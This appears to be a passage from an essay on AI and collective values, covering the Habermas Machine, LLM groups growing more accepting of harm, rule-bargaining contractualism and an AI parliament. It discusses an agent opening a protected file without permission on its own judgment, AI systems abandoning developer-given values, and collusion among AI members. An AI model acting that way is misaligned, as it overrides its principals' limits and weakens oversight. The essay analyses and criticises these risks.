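To find out what people can accept together, researchers can have them deliberate. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind built a system to mediate such discussions, which they described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people can reach rational agreement by exchanging reasons under fair conditions. It works as follows:

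1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question of public policy.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule, the Schulze method, combines the predicted rankings and selects a winner.
5. The members read the winning statement and write criticisms of it.
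6. The system uses the criticisms to draft and select a revised statement, and the members judge the result.

The voting rule in the fourth step can change which draft wins. Under the Schulze method, a draft that would beat every other draft in a head-to-head vote always wins, so in the pasture example the method would choose landholding, whereas the Borda count chose the mixture. The minority can therefore best influence the outcome through the drafts, and the written criticisms give it a second opportunity.

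Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and found them clearer, more informative and less biased. Afterwards, members' views had often moved closer together. In an analysis of the texts, successful statements appeared to keep to the majority's position while incorporating dissenting views. Tessler and colleagues obtained similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

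A preference of 56% is a modest advantage, since 50% would mean that the two were equally popular. Participants never spoke to each other, so they could not question one another's facts or ask what others would give up, and the system did not check facts. This is quite different from the exchange of reasons that Habermas had in mind. Because a model predicts the members' rankings, its predictions could be wrong for someone with unusual views, and the system could discard the draft she would have liked best before she saw it.

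People can also endorse a statement without resolving their disagreement. A village might unanimously accept that "the pasture should be shared fairly, with regard to both land and need", and still quarrel about how many cows each household may graze. Participants in the experiments had no comparable stake in what they endorsed. The system's language model dates from 2022, and newer ones may well write better statements, but that would not show what people would do if an agreement required them to give something up.

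### Language models that deliberate

Having language models discuss moral questions among themselves would be cheaper than having people do it. Keshmirian and colleagues tested whether such discussion changes the models' moral judgements, using GPT-4.1 and five models that anyone can download and run. Each model rated moral dilemmas from 1 to 7, first alone and then in discussion with one or two copies of itself. The copies exchanged arguments for six rounds and tried to reach a shared judgement.

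When the dilemma involved harming someone directly, such as pushing the man off the footbridge, all six models gave the harm higher approval ratings in groups than alone, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. With all models' ratings pooled, the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 80% higher in groups. When the harm was indirect, such as diverting the trolley, discussion made no significant difference to the ratings.

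The explanation for the shift is unclear. The paper reports that the groups became more impartial, showing more equal concern for strangers and familiar people. But its separate estimates for impartiality are negative for five of the six models, three of them significantly. In the same analysis, five of the six became significantly more willing to accept harm as a means to a good end. This greater acceptance of harm fits the ratings of the dilemmas better and is also more worrying. Keshmirian and colleagues give the example of a group of medical systems becoming willing to sacrifice a patient for the greater good, despite a doctor's duty to do no harm.

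The result resembles the shift in some human groups, but it can't have come from compromise, because the copies had no differing interests to reconcile. So developers who test a model alone may not learn how several copies will behave together. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest assigning the members different starting positions, or adding dissenters, to see whether the shift weakens.

### Teaching machines to bargain or to adapt

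Developers can also write down the values they want. In Constitutional AI, a method developed by Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a written document, and developers then train it on the results. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in 2026. But rules need interpretation, and a system that has learned one may fail to revise it when needed, like the delegate who simply believed in the 30% rule.

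Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that systems treat rules as shortcuts to the agreement that the affected people would reach. This applies to machines the theory that people use such shortcuts themselves. A system could follow an existing rule, imagine what would happen if everyone acted the same way, simulate a negotiation, or ask the people concerned. It should choose the method *m* that maximises the expected value of

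Δ*u*₁ × Δ*u*₂ × … × Δ*u*<sub>*N*</sub> − *C*,

where each Δ*u* is one person's gain from the arrangement that the method produces, and *C* is the cost of using the method. The product of the gains is the quantity that the Nash bargaining solution maximises.

In the dairy example, the custom of splitting the cheese equally gave a product of 400, and the ideal bargain gave 625. If following the custom carries no computing penalty and simulating the bargain carries a penalty of 100, the system should simulate the bargain, because 625 minus 100 is 525, which is more than 400. If the penalty for simulating is 300, the system should follow the custom, because 325 is less than 400.

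The formula becomes harder to apply as the number of people grows. Suppose that simulating a bargain would raise each person's gain from 10 to 11. With two people, the product of their gains rises by 21, but with six people it rises by 771,561. Somebody would have to decide how to weigh these increases against the computation required, and that decision would largely determine how often the system deliberates. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way to make their proposal precise.

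They also tested the idea on 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In one, the agent can't reach a research collaborator and must decide whether to open her protected file without permission. In half the cases, following the rule and simulating a bargain led to the same answer. In the other half, everyone would benefit if the agent broke the rule. Models told to follow rules used little computing but did badly on the second kind of case. Models told to simulate a bargain were nearly always right but used the most computing. Models told to choose between the two methods fell in between on both accuracy and computing.

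However, Levine and colleagues decided which answers were right, and in the hard cases they counted whatever a bargain would produce as right. The experiment therefore shows that models can follow instructions to reason this way, but not that the people affected would have agreed. An agent working to finish its task might too easily conclude that the file's owner wouldn't mind. People with an advantage often judge fairness in their own favour, and a machine that acts for one party could learn the same bias.

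The proposal still has an advantage over training on rules alone. Levine and colleagues imagine a town that bans noise after 10 p.m., where all the neighbours have agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve. A system that took account of the agreement and the ban's purpose could treat the party as an exception. If the neighbours later changed their minds, it could apply the ban again.

Joel Leibo, Alexander Vezhnevets and colleagues doubt that developers should assume rational people would agree on a single ethics if they talked for long enough (*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, 2025). They want AI systems to learn what is *appropriate* in a given place and role, as people do when they joke differently at a wedding and at a funeral. In their view, communities should be able to adapt these systems to their own norms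 and keep revising them, and many overlapping bodies should share in governing the systems.

This approach would suit the many norms that differ between communities without either side being mistaken. It would work less well for disputes within a community. A system that learned what is appropriate in the herder's village would recommend the land quota, even if only the largest landowner's power kept it in force. Overlapping authorities might help, because the herder could appeal to a district or a court with different rules. But someone would then have to decide which authority prevails, and the landowner and the herder would probably disagree about that too.

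### Acting only on common ground

A more cautious approach is to have machines act only on the values people share. In the online essay *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Dearnaley proposes that "human values" should mean the preferences humans evolved to have. These include what individuals want for themselves and their families, and evolved compromises that help people live together. For example, a person may want all the money in the bank but also accept that most of it belongs to others.

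Dearnaley offers this as an alternative to *coherent extrapolated volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, then act on the desires that converged. It is uncertain whether any desires would converge, but evolved preferences already exist, so researchers can study them.

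Dearnaley thinks these preferences give only an approximate *partial ordering* of outcomes, which ranks some pairs of outcomes but not others. Nearly everyone would rank a ruined pasture below both the land quota and equal shares, but shared intuitions may not settle whether the quota or equal shares is better. Many sets of goals would fit such an ordering, and Dearnaley expects societies to choose among them according to their circumstances. So the proposal might stop a machine from doing something almost everybody would hate, but it would not determine how a machine should settle most of the disputes in which a group needs a compromise.

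The reach of the shared intuitions is also uncertain. Dearnaley argues that people evolved to count every member of their society in questions of fairness, and that in a world joined by trade this means everyone. But the Kenyan herders felt less obliged to cooperate with strangers the more their cultures differed, so people may not apply fairness that widely. Dearnaley accepts that evolutionary psychology is immature and that many of its explanations are still only plausible stories. When evolved preferences harm people in modern conditions, as a taste for sugar can, he thinks the machines should discuss with us what we would want on reflection, which brings back part of Yudkowsky's proposal.

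Dale and Saad worry that a capable AI system might come to doubt moral beliefs because of their evolutionary origin and abandon the values its developers gave it, whether or not the argument for doubt is sound. They think it would usually be safer for a system to change its values too little than too much, because people could make any missing changes later.

They therefore suggest giving power to a parliament of AI systems that think in different ways and can act only when most or all of them agree. Developers could vary the members' designs, training data or instructions. To test a parliament, they could give it fabricated evidence of a dubious evolutionary origin for our belief that early death is bad, then ask it to vote on killing an imaginary person in return for a slightly larger budget. If the rules required unanimity, one member's refusal would prevent the killing.

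The parliament is safer when its members make different mistakes. If each of three members has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a terrible act, and their mistakes are independent, all three will approve it 0.1% of the time, compared with 10% if they always make the same mistakes. Strimling and colleagues found correlated errors, which suggests that models from different companies would fall somewhere in between. Dale and Saad also warn that debate between members could lead to groupthink or collusion, and they consider having members reason and vote separately. The shift that Keshmirian and colleagues found supports this caution, although their groups, unlike a parliament, consisted of identical copies.

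Dale and Saad acknowledge that a parliament which mostly does nothing would be dangerous if it controlled a car on a motorway, where waiting can kill. Inaction also favours some people over others. If such a parliament governed the herder's village and needed unanimity to change a rule, the herder would have to persuade every member to get equal shares, while the largest landowner would need only one member's support to keep the land quota.
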